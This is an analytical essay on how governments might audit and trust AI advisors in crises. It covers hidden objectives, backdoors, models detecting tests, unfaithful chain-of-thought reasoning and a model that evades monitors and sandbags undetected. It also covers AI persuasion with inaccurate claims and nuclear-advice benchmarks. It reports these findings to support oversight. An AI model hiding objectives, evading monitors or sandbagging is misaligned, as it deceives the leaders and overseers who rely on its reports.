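A novice can ask other people about an expert's competence and motives. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows nothing about cancer can still take a report's sponsor into account. An AI advisor has no salary, but it may have inclinations that its training gave it by accident or that its supplier put there on purpose.

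An auditor can do things to a model that nobody can do to a human adviser, such as asking it the same question a thousand times or reading what it learned from. Finnveden lists several tests that outside evaluators could publish:

- ask pairs of questions that differ only in what they imply for a sensitive subject, and compare how evasive the answers are and which sources they use
- check whether the model contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences
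- run lie-detection tests on the model
- let people discuss a topic with the model, then see whether they answer questions about it better or worse than before

A state might first test an advisor by giving it a real dispute twice, the second time with the countries' names swapped. If the advisor recommends sanctions when one country steals naval secrets and quiet talks when another does the same, auditors should find out why.

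In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could uncover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to please the automated raters used in its training, including by exploiting the raters' known mistakes, then asked four teams who did not know this to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team, which had only the access an ordinary customer has, failed.

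A government that rents its advisor over the internet would be auditing it under the fourth team's conditions. The experiment also tested only one planted objective, which the model had learned to act on in many situations, so it gives little idea of how often auditors would miss an objective that the model acts on in only a few.

A backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, is the hardest thing to find. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman describes models that behave normally until they meet a phrase that would never come up by chance. He compares the problem to checking whether Windows gives an intelligence agency secret access. Russia or China could search the program and might find one flaw, but could not be sure of finding them all. An audit of an advisor can likewise prove that it is dishonest, but a clean result means only that these auditors found nothing with these methods.

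Shulman therefore also wants methods that make a backdoor harmless without finding it, such as extra training that limits how the model reacts to a trigger, or a majority vote among models. The vote would work if one supplier had planted the trigger in its own model, but not if all the models had learned from the same poisoned documents.

### When the test is not the real thing

All of these checks rely on questions whose answers eventually become known, and skill on those questions may not carry over to the uncheckable ones, where a leader most wants to trust the advice. An excellent record on elections and interest rates is little evidence of how an advisor would judge the first use of a nuclear weapon since 1945. Forethought suggests that an advisor's record on the parts of a scenario that do come true could support trust in its advice on the parts nobody can check yet. That is reasonable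 when the parts are similar, as when a forecast of troop movements in May supports one for July. The support is much weaker for a forecast of what the rival will do after it loses a city.

For questions about events years ahead, Finnveden suggests past-casting, which means testing a model that has read only text written before a cutoff date. The cutoff could be 30 or even 300 years back, to see which ways of reasoning would have predicted what followed. The longest versions would need huge amounts of artificial text because too little old writing exists. Models that know the present would probably have to write it without revealing what happened after the cutoff.

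Honesty in routine matters may not carry over to war either. Imagine one advisor that is always honest and another that misleads only in a real war. Both would answer a thousand routine questions honestly. As with the guru's followers, the ratio is 1, so those answers give the president no reason to think she has the honest one. She might have other grounds for thinking the second kind very unlikely, such as knowledge of how the developers trained the advisor.

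Models can often tell a test from a real situation, which makes this more worrying for governments. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for the people in the study. In another 2025 experiment, Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's model o3 not to act covertly against its instructions. The share of test cases in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more likely to remark that it was in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced the covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

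An AI advisor could probably tell a real national crisis from a test. In a real crisis the cables are urgent, the names are real and the numbers add up, while test scenarios tend to be tidier than real events. Finnveden makes a related point when he warns that an AI that can mislead people about distant events could probably also mislead them about next week's events in "recognizably rare, high-stakes situations".

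Governments could test an advisor on past crises that never became public, using archives that outside researchers lack. Officials could give the advisor the original reports one day at a time, through the same channel and in the same format as live intelligence. The model could not have learned the known outcome in training, and it would have more trouble telling the test from a real crisis. There would be few such cases, they would be dated, and the archives would record only what happened under the option the government chose. They would still test crisis advice better than questions about interest rates would.

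Officials could also make real crises look like tests. If the advisor gets realistic exercises every week, a live crisis may not stand out. The officials would then have to make sure they never confuse the two themselves.

### Verification by parties that distrust one another

Everything so far assumes that the president trusts her auditors, but other people must trust them too if the advice is to settle an argument in parliament or support a treaty. Shulman proposes that computer scientists of the left and the right each train a model to predict events accurately, then use tools that examine its internal workings to find what it represents as true rather than what would please a faction. He expects their models to give the same answers, much as geologists of every religion agree about when the dinosaurs lived. Voters who don't understand the methods could still see that political opponents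 had reached the same result.

Finnveden writes that institutions with different political loyalties could either all inspect one central system or each train their own and see whether the systems converge. Either way, he wants as many people as possible to trust at least one technically competent institution.

If the left's model and the right's model agree, that is good evidence that neither side rigged the answer, because the two sides would have rigged it differently. It is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because both models learned mostly from the same public writing and may have picked up the same mistake from it.

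An opposition party is a useful inspector only if it would sometimes approve. If it would denounce the president's advisor whether or not the system had a fault, its denunciation is no more informative than a blind follower's agreement. Both sides should therefore agree on the tests before either knows what the advisor will recommend. Shulman points to a similar practice in science, where some journals decide whether to publish a study based on its plan, before anyone has seen the results. The findings of these studies seem to hold up well when others repeat the work, while perhaps half of the studies in prestigious journals do not.

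In a crisis, the evidence is secret, and inspectors who cannot see it cannot tell whether the advisor interpreted it fairly. A few opposition legislators with security clearance could review it, as members of intelligence committees do in some countries. That would protect against a president who adjusts the advisor to suit herself, but the public would have to trust the legislators' account.

Trust is harder to establish when two rival states want one advisor to propose terms that both can accept. Wiblin suggested to Shulman that each side could inspect all the training data and retrain the model from scratch, to confirm that the data produce that model. Shulman thought this too optimistic. People have planted deliberate flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, so full access does not guarantee that an inspector will notice tampering. Access does help, because a longer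 record of how the model was made gives a cheat more chances to make a mistake.

Shulman expects the problem to become fairly easy once the technology is mature, since each state could then train its own advisor from textbook knowledge. The dangerous period comes before that, when one state is ahead. That state may refuse to hand over its best model because the model is much of its bargaining power, and the state that is behind cannot build an equal one.

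Shulman's answer for that period relies on the fact that checking an argument is often easier than finding it. The weaker state would question the stronger state's advisor and have its own, less capable model cross-examine the replies. It would impose rules, for example that every answer must be consistent with earlier ones and that the other side must film its experiments. If the rules are good enough, only a truthful advisor can satisfy them, even if the advisor is more capable than the model questioning it. Each state could first test its rules at home by training a model to lie within them and seeing whether the lies are caught.

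Shulman mentions an early experiment of this kind by the research group Redwood Research. The researchers had GPT-4 write programs with hidden backdoors and tested procedures for getting useful code from it without letting a backdoor through. The procedures helped but were not perfect, and programming is a favourable case because anyone can run the code and see what it does. This kind of cross-examination might work fairly well for claims about the past and present, such as how many missiles a state has destroyed, because inspectors can trace them to a site. The weaker model has much less to check when the claim is that the treaty will still suit both sides in ten years.

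## Explained advice and bare recommendations

A government that requires its advisor to explain its recommendations can check the reasoning, question the goals behind it, and justify its decisions to the public. If the advisor recommends calling up the reserves because a rival has built field hospitals, an officer may remember that the rival builds them for the same exercise every autumn. A farm minister may notice that the argument ignores the harvest, and dispute the goal behind the advice as well as the facts. When parliament asks why 80,000 people had to leave their jobs, the government can give reasons that its critics can examine.

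However, staff need time to read the reasons, and the rival keeps acting while they do. A government that accepts only advice the advisor can explain also loses the benefit of any skill the advisor cannot put into words. And people can accept bad advice because it is explained fluently.

The earlier example of a threat that is real with probability 0.3 gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Acting there meant a loss of 20 and ignoring a real threat meant a loss of 100, so a government that follows an advisor who is right a share *a* of the time loses 44 − 38*a* on average. If the advisor is right 90% of the time, the average loss is 9.8. If its reasons let the staff catch half of its errors, and the staff never reject good advice, the loss falls to 7.9, so the reasons are worth having as long as the delay adds less than 1.9 to the loss. But if advice limited to what the advisor can explain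 is right only 80% of the time, the staff would have to catch half of the errors just to bring the loss back to 9.8.

### Why a biased advisor cannot give a precise answer

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. A bare recommendation is cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such talk can convey when the speaker's goals differ slightly from the listener's.

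Let *θ* be the share of the reserves that the president would call up if she knew everything the advisor knows. It can be anything from 0 to 1, and all values are equally likely. The advisor knows *θ* and always wants to call up 0.1 more than that, perhaps because its training leaned on the memoirs of generals. The president knows about this bias. If she calls up a share *x*, the losses are

$$\text{president: } (x-\theta)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{advisor: } (x-\theta-0.1)^2$$

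Suppose *θ* is 0.4. If the president took the advisor's number at face value, the advisor would say 0.5 and get exactly what it wants. She can foresee this and subtract 0.1, but then the advisor has a reason to add more, so no exact number stays believable.

Crawford and Sobel proved that the advisor can only tell her, in effect, which interval *θ* lies in. At the boundary between two intervals, the advisor must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise it would misreport values close to the boundary. Alexander Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from an MIT course on game theory, turns this condition into a rule that links each boundary to the two before it. With *b* for the bias,

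$$\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b$$

With two messages, the boundaries are 0, *θ*₁ and 1, so 1 = 2*θ*₁ + 0.4 and *θ*₁ is 0.3. "A small call-up" then means that *θ* is below 0.3, and the president calls up 15%, the middle of that range. "A large call-up" means that *θ* is above 0.3, and she calls up 65%. At exactly 0.3 the advisor would like 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%. With three messages, the same rule gives 1 = 3*θ*₁ + 1.2, which would put the first boundary below zero. This advisor can therefore make at most two messages credible. If it recommends calling up 62%, the president should treat that as no more precise than "a large call-up".

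| What the president has to go on | Her expected loss |
|---|---|
| No advice, so she calls up half | 0.083 |
| The two credible messages | 0.031 |
| A binding promise to do whatever the advisor says | 0.009 |
| Proof of *θ* | 0 |

The two messages also leave the advisor with an expected loss of 0.041, so it too would be better off if it could make her believe an exact figure. A smaller bias allows a more precise answer. If *b* were 0.01, seven messages would be credible, while at 0.25 or more the advisor could tell her nothing useful.

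Asking follow-up questions can help a little. In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) found that several rounds of conversation can achieve more than a single message can, and that two rounds are enough when the bias is as small as 0.1.

The model assumes an advisor that anticipates how the president will correct its advice. A language model might overstate every call-up by 0.1 because of its training, without trying to get its way. The president's staff could measure that error on past cases and subtract it. A more capable advisor will predict the president's reactions better, and if it also has goals of its own, Crawford and Sobel's result starts to apply to it.

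### Reasons that contain evidence

The cheap-talk result changes when the advisor can prove what it says. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose the advisor holds documents that prove the value of *θ*, and the president knows it has them. If *θ* is 0.9, the advisor shows her the documents because it wants a large call-up. If it shows her nothing, she will suspect that *θ* is low. An advisor that knows *θ* is 0.2 would like a 30% call-up, so it does better by proving 0.2 than by letting her assume zero. The same reasoning works for every value, so the president learns the truth even though the advisor is still biased.

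This depends on her knowing that the advisor has the proof. If she thinks it may have found nothing, it can leave out an awkward photograph and she will not know whether it is hiding something. A government can limit this by keeping its own log of every document the advisor opened and having an analyst read a sample of those that the explanation leaves out.

Evidence also covers only part of a strategic argument. A photograph can show how many tanks are at the border, but no document proves that an ally will keep its promise once fighting starts. On that point, even a twenty-page explanation may give a state no more reason to believe the advisor than a bare recommendation would.

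### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation may still contain a sound argument, just as a proof can be valid without showing how the mathematician found it. But a leader who wants to know whether the advisor has a bias, or what it would recommend if the facts changed, needs a faithful explanation.

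A common test is to plant a hint, such as a note next to an exam question that suggests one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In tests that Yanda Chen and colleagues published in 2025, reasoning models that used a hint acknowledged it less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which the answer changes to match a misleading hint while the written reasoning stays almost the same.

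More encouragingly, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 research that found a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot do the task without it. It also cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Judging whether to mobilise is hard, so an advisor would probably need much of its written reasoning. But a bias towards one side needs no intermediate steps, so it could shape the conclusion without appearing in the text.

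*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stick to a source document when it conflicts with what their training favours. In 65.1% of its chains of thought, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, mostly discussed the document's structure and never mentioned that it was departing from it. A minister who asked for a neutral summary of a hostile government's white paper could spot the problem in Claude's reasoning if she remembered exactly what she had asked for, but she could not spot it in GPT-4o's.

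Newer models can be harder to monitor. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, calls the change a "substantial decrease".

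OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well be the better-behaved model, but OpenAI is less able to confirm this by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

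Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts worried more about Astra's design than about Astra itself. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times and so can do more of their reasoning before writing anything down. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

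### Testing a reason by changing the facts

A good explanation should tell the leader what would change the advice. Language models are often bad at this. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (November 2026) had models explain why a request had been refused, then changed the request exactly as the explanation proposed and applied the decision rule again. With one set of instructions, 81% to 86% of the explanations proposed a usable change, but the change got the request allowed only 17% to 21% of the time. When the models were given the smallest change that would work, 30% to 69% of their explanations gave advice that succeeded.

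Changing the facts and asking the model again is more reliable. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this automatically. In one case, Google's model Gemma misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. The program's "max" and "min" parameters did not do what their names suggested. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. A full investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2.

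Karvonen and colleagues also had an AI system predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that read the model's internal activity did not improve the system's predictions beyond what it could infer from the conversation alone. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier experiments on models with a deliberately planted quirk. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their own system's written explanations are often compelling and probably often partly wrong, so they score only the measured effects of the edits.

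A defence ministry could copy the method. If the advisor's explanation gives the field hospitals as the deciding factor, the staff delete every report that mentions them and ask for a recommendation 30 more times. If the advice stays the same, the hospitals probably were not the deciding factor. The staff have to find all the reports, since one embassy cable that mentions the hospitals would spoil the test. The test shows only which facts the advice depends on, and somebody still has to judge whether it should depend on them.

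### Explanations that persuade

An AI advisor's reasons help a government find errors only if its staff can tell good reasons from bad ones. Older research found that explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's conclusion, whether or not it is correct.

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder version of the problem. Explanations helped on balance by raising the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but they did not help people catch errors. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The calculation above required the staff to catch half of the errors without rejecting any good advice. Even with explanations, these participants caught fewer than 40% of the errors and rejected about a quarter of the good advice.

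An advisor that set out to persuade would be much more dangerous. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had weeks to prepare. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

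The researchers then limited an AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. An explanation full of specific facts may therefore persuade a president because it looks checkable, whether or not anyone checks it.

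The effect also extended to donations. In the last study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But in a crisis, the president only has to stay persuaded until she signs the order. On the other hand, the participants were paid volunteers with no staff to check the claims, and the AI systems had instructions to persuade. A leader's own advisor should have the opposite instructions, though she may not be able to tell whether it follows them.

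Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest limiting the length of explanations as a simple precaution. A ministry could allow the advisor five claims per recommendation, each with a source, and require its staff to check all five before the president reads them. The limit would remove some useful detail, along with much of what made the AI systems more persuasive than people.

Advisors can also persuade by appealing to a leader's values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and built three advisors for each of them. For example, someone who cares more about friends than achievement might have to choose between a friend's party and preparing a work presentation. One advisor recommends the party because going shows care, and another recommends it because going would improve their reputation. The third recommends staying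 at home because a friendship lasts longer if they don't overextend themselves.

Participants most often wanted to consult the third kind of advisor, which shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the advisor that matched both their values and the expected decision and 29% for the one that matched only the decision. This is encouraging, since a leader may be willing to hear a contrary recommendation if it starts from what she cares about. But it also means an advisor that knows her values can put almost any recommendation in terms she likes.

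Park and colleagues did not measure whether the advice changed anyone's mind, and their dilemmas were about dinners and jobs. The preference also disappeared when participants picked advisors for new tasks. The share who wanted no advisor rose with the advisor's role, from 12% when they would only consult it to 27% when it would draft a message for them and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

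### Training models to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to produce arguments that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learns to judge whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, is trained sometimes to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts and sometimes to write wrong ones that fool it. The verifier learns from both, and the process repeats.

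People with little time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. So the same training that made honest arguments easier to check also produced a model that was better at deceiving people.

The prover also got fewer answers right (60%) than a model trained only to be correct (80%), a gap Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. The solver learns only to find the right answer, and the translator learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer.

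| Model in Kim and Lee's test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model that solves and explains, trained much like Kirchner and colleagues' | 22.3% |

On this evidence, accuracy and checkable reasons need not conflict. But Kim and Lee used small, old models and school mathematics, and they did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They also suspect some of the tax arises because the prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. A government could not simply train a translator for strategic advice in the same way, because the training needs problems with known answers, which strategic choices rarely have.

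The translator also makes an unfaithful explanation more likely, because the system that writes the argument is not the one that found the answer. This hardly matters when the reader can check every step, as in arithmetic. But many steps in an argument about a rival's intentions rest on judgment, so the translator might give the reader a good argument for a recommendation that the solver reached because of a bias.

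### When a bare recommendation is good enough

A leader sometimes does better to follow advice without being given reasons. In the cheap-talk example, a binding promise to do whatever the advisor says cut the president's expected loss from 0.031 to 0.009. The promise works because it removes her power to correct the advisor, and with it the advisor's reason to exaggerate. It has to be binding because if she could still change her mind after hearing "50%", she would call up 40%, and the advisor would have reason to exaggerate again.

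A government can make such a promise for a narrow case, for example with a standing order that air bases disperse their aircraft whenever the advisor warns of an incoming strike. There would be no time to read the advisor's reasons, and a false alarm would waste some fuel and disrupt one night. The order is safe only if the advisor's bias is small. If the advisor favored calling up more reserves than the president would, by half of the total, a promise to obey it would do her twice as much harm as having no advice. Before she makes the promise, she therefore needs good evidence about the advisor's bias and its record on the same kind of question.

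Sometimes the advisor has no stake in the choice it is asked about. In an example in Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods and wants the customer to buy one, no matter which. The customer has no reason to believe a claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an advisor biased towards action may be a poor guide to whether the government should act but a good guide to which of two sanctions would work better.

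Bare advice is also less risky when the government can undo what it does. Another reconnaissance flight takes few resources, and the photographs will soon show whether it was worthwhile. Signing away a province is different, because a mistake lasts and voters will want to know why it happened. If the leader can only cite the advisor's good record, voters can judge that record but have no argument about the province to dispute.

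## Value judgments hidden in recommendations

A recommendation can come with good reasons and still depend on a value judgment that nobody has stated. Suppose a rival demands the fishing rights in disputed waters. Giving them up would cost the government 10 and end the dispute, while refusing carries a 5% risk of war. If *W* is the loss from a war, the expected losses are

$$\text{concede: } 10 \qquad\qquad \text{refuse: } 0.05 \times W$$

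Refusing is better if *W* is below 200, and conceding is better if it is above 200. As with the decision to call up the reserves, two advisors can agree on every fact and still give opposite advice, here because one puts *W* at 150 and the other at 400.

*W* combines several judgments, including how much weight to give foreign deaths. Suppose the war would kill 20,000 of the government's own citizens, which counts as a loss of 100, and 60,000 of the rival's. If foreign deaths count for nothing, *W* is 100 and the government should refuse. If they count as much as domestic deaths, *W* is 400 and it should concede. The advice changes at the point where a foreign life counts for a third of a domestic one. Few governments have written down what weight they give foreign lives.

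The cost of the concession depends on how much the government values the future. If the fishing is worth 1 a year for ever and the government discounts future losses by 10% a year, the concession costs 10. At 2% a year it costs 50, and conceding makes sense only if *W* is above 1,000. The decision also depends on the leader's attitude to risk. If the 5% is the midpoint of estimates from 2% to 8% and the discount rate is 10%, a leader who wants to be safe against the worst estimate should concede once *W* is above 125.

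An advisor's advice can imply these numbers even if the advisor has no such numbers itself. If we accept the 5% and the 10, the advice to concede implies that a war is worse than 200.

### Deciding that the evidence is good enough

Values also enter before anyone compares the options. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. He noted that people want far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

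An advisor makes a value judgment when it has to write either "the rival is preparing to attack" or "the rival is holding an exercise". If missing an attack is *k* times as bad as raising a false alarm, it should warn when the probability of an attack exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and 10% if missing an attack is nine times as bad. At a probability of 30%, two honest analysts with the same evidence could write different sentences because they weigh the mistakes differently.

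The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should only report probabilities and leave decisions to others. This suits AI forecasters, which can estimate a probability for almost any event. But Rudner had already argued that settling on a probability also means accepting the hypothesis that the evidence supports it.

In 2000 Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to the smaller choices scientists make during their research. In one of her examples, pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer in rats examined the same liver slides and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours lowers the chance of missing a danger but raises the chance that a harmless dose looks dangerous.

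An advisor with 10,000 reports makes many choices that involve value judgments, such as whether a blurred shape is a field hospital and which twenty reports belong in the summary. Jeffrey's proposal still removes the largest value judgment from the advice. To find the smaller ones, staff could have the advisor reverse its decisions on all the borderline reports and see how much the 30% estimate changes.

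### What models recommend to different states

Jensen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, worked with the company Scale AI to measure such leanings. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void and must choose between accepting the border and occupying the disputed area. The researchers varied the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions, none of which had a correct answer.

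When given only two options, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended that the United States and Britain use force in more than half of the escalation scenarios. No model recommended force that often for China, India or Russia. Differences between the models were statistically significant only for escalation. Every model recommended strong intervention less often when it could choose a middle option.

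The researchers called the differences between countries biases. Four of them later worked on a second benchmark, whose paper cautions that calling a difference a bias requires a neutral reference point and that some differences may be strategically appropriate. Swapping the countries' names therefore shows that a model treats them differently, but deciding whether it should is another value judgment.

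The second benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight newer models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. Changing which state made the decision and adding sentences to some versions expanded these to 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of their answers, but the share recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. On average, they recommended one or the other in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine. In a smaller follow-up, for example, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

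The models often contradicted themselves when the researchers repeated a prompt.

| Model | Crisis prompts with the same answer all five times | Crisis prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
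| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

A president who asks a model once may get advice that the same model would reverse if asked again. Restraint in one area did not carry over to others. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%) and declined to cooperate on arms control in 69% of its answers.

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so the results don't show whether experts would have been more consistent or more restrained.

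### The same question in another language

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisors to Alpha, a fictional nation in the last round of a contest with Beta over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would destroy Beta and win the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected the models to win, and there was no mention of civilians. Touchent asked in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times for each situation. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch.

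| Situation | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha is losing | 97% | 90% |
| The two sides are level | 93% | 17% |
| Alpha is already winning | 40% | 0% |

Most of the effect came from the language of the reasoning. For the situation in which Alpha is already winning, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. In that situation, Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese (13%) than in English (53%), but always launched in French and Portuguese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

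Like the rules of Payne's simulation, these rules favour escalation. They assign no value to the lives of Beta's people, so a model that follows them literally has little reason not to launch. In Japanese, Claude often wrote about the moral harm anyway. When Alpha was already winning, 13 of Claude's 30 English answers used moral vocabulary, and only one of those 13 recommended a launch, compared with 11 of the other 17. This doesn't prove that the moral reasoning caused the restraint, because the model produced the reasoning and the decision together.

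The game is very different from a real crisis, and Claude Opus 4.6's translation of the prompts could have affected the results. Still, a Japanese ministry and a British one could ask the same model about the same facts and get different advice. A government could make use of this by asking in several languages. If the answers differ, the recommendation may well depend on a value judgment that needs a person's attention.

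### Whether models have stable values

Researchers disagree about whether models have values, meaning preferences that stay the same when the question changes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. The researchers then looked for a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. Larger models' choices fitted such a function better. From GPT-4o's choices, the researchers calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

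Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with a neutral option, and GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time. When they removed that option, it ranked the countries again. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also offered 24 models neutral answers, "equal preference" and "depends", and the models chose one of the two in 48% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* also found that trivial changes, such as reversing the order of the answers, often shifted models' survey answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

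Later work supports parts of both positions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that rankings fitted to seven newer models predicted 94% of their other choices. But the models did not produce noticeably better work for outcomes they ranked highly. Prompts told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay or translation won a competition. Judges preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome to work done for a low-ranked one only 51% of the time. Asking directly for effort raised the quality much more. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models estimate people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function fitted the estimates.

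Khan and colleagues are probably right that the forced choice created much of GPT-4o's ranking. But this is not very reassuring for a government, because a crisis often forces a choice too. If a state must decide by Friday whether to call up its reserves, waiting is also a choice. Zhou and Ackerman's result is not very reassuring either, since an advisor can affect a decision through its recommendations without working harder for the outcome it favours.

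Unstable values would also be harder to correct for than stable ones. If an advisor always treated a war as a loss of 150, a president who puts the loss at 400 could adjust for that, but not if the figure implied by its advice changed with how her staff worded the question.

### Where the values come from

Some of a model's values probably come from the text it learned from. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences resemble one another, and suspect the cause is overlapping training data. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing reflects the memory of the atomic bombings. But he could not inspect the training data, and the Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 written answers.

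Developers typically have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind those people prefer. If they like calm, balanced answers, the model may become more cautious about the use of force, even though nobody has decided how cautious a defence ministry's advisor should be.

Developers also publish documents describing the behaviour they want, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These help a government see what the developer intended, but they mostly set out principles, such as honesty and avoiding harm, that don't specify how an advisor should weigh lives against territory.

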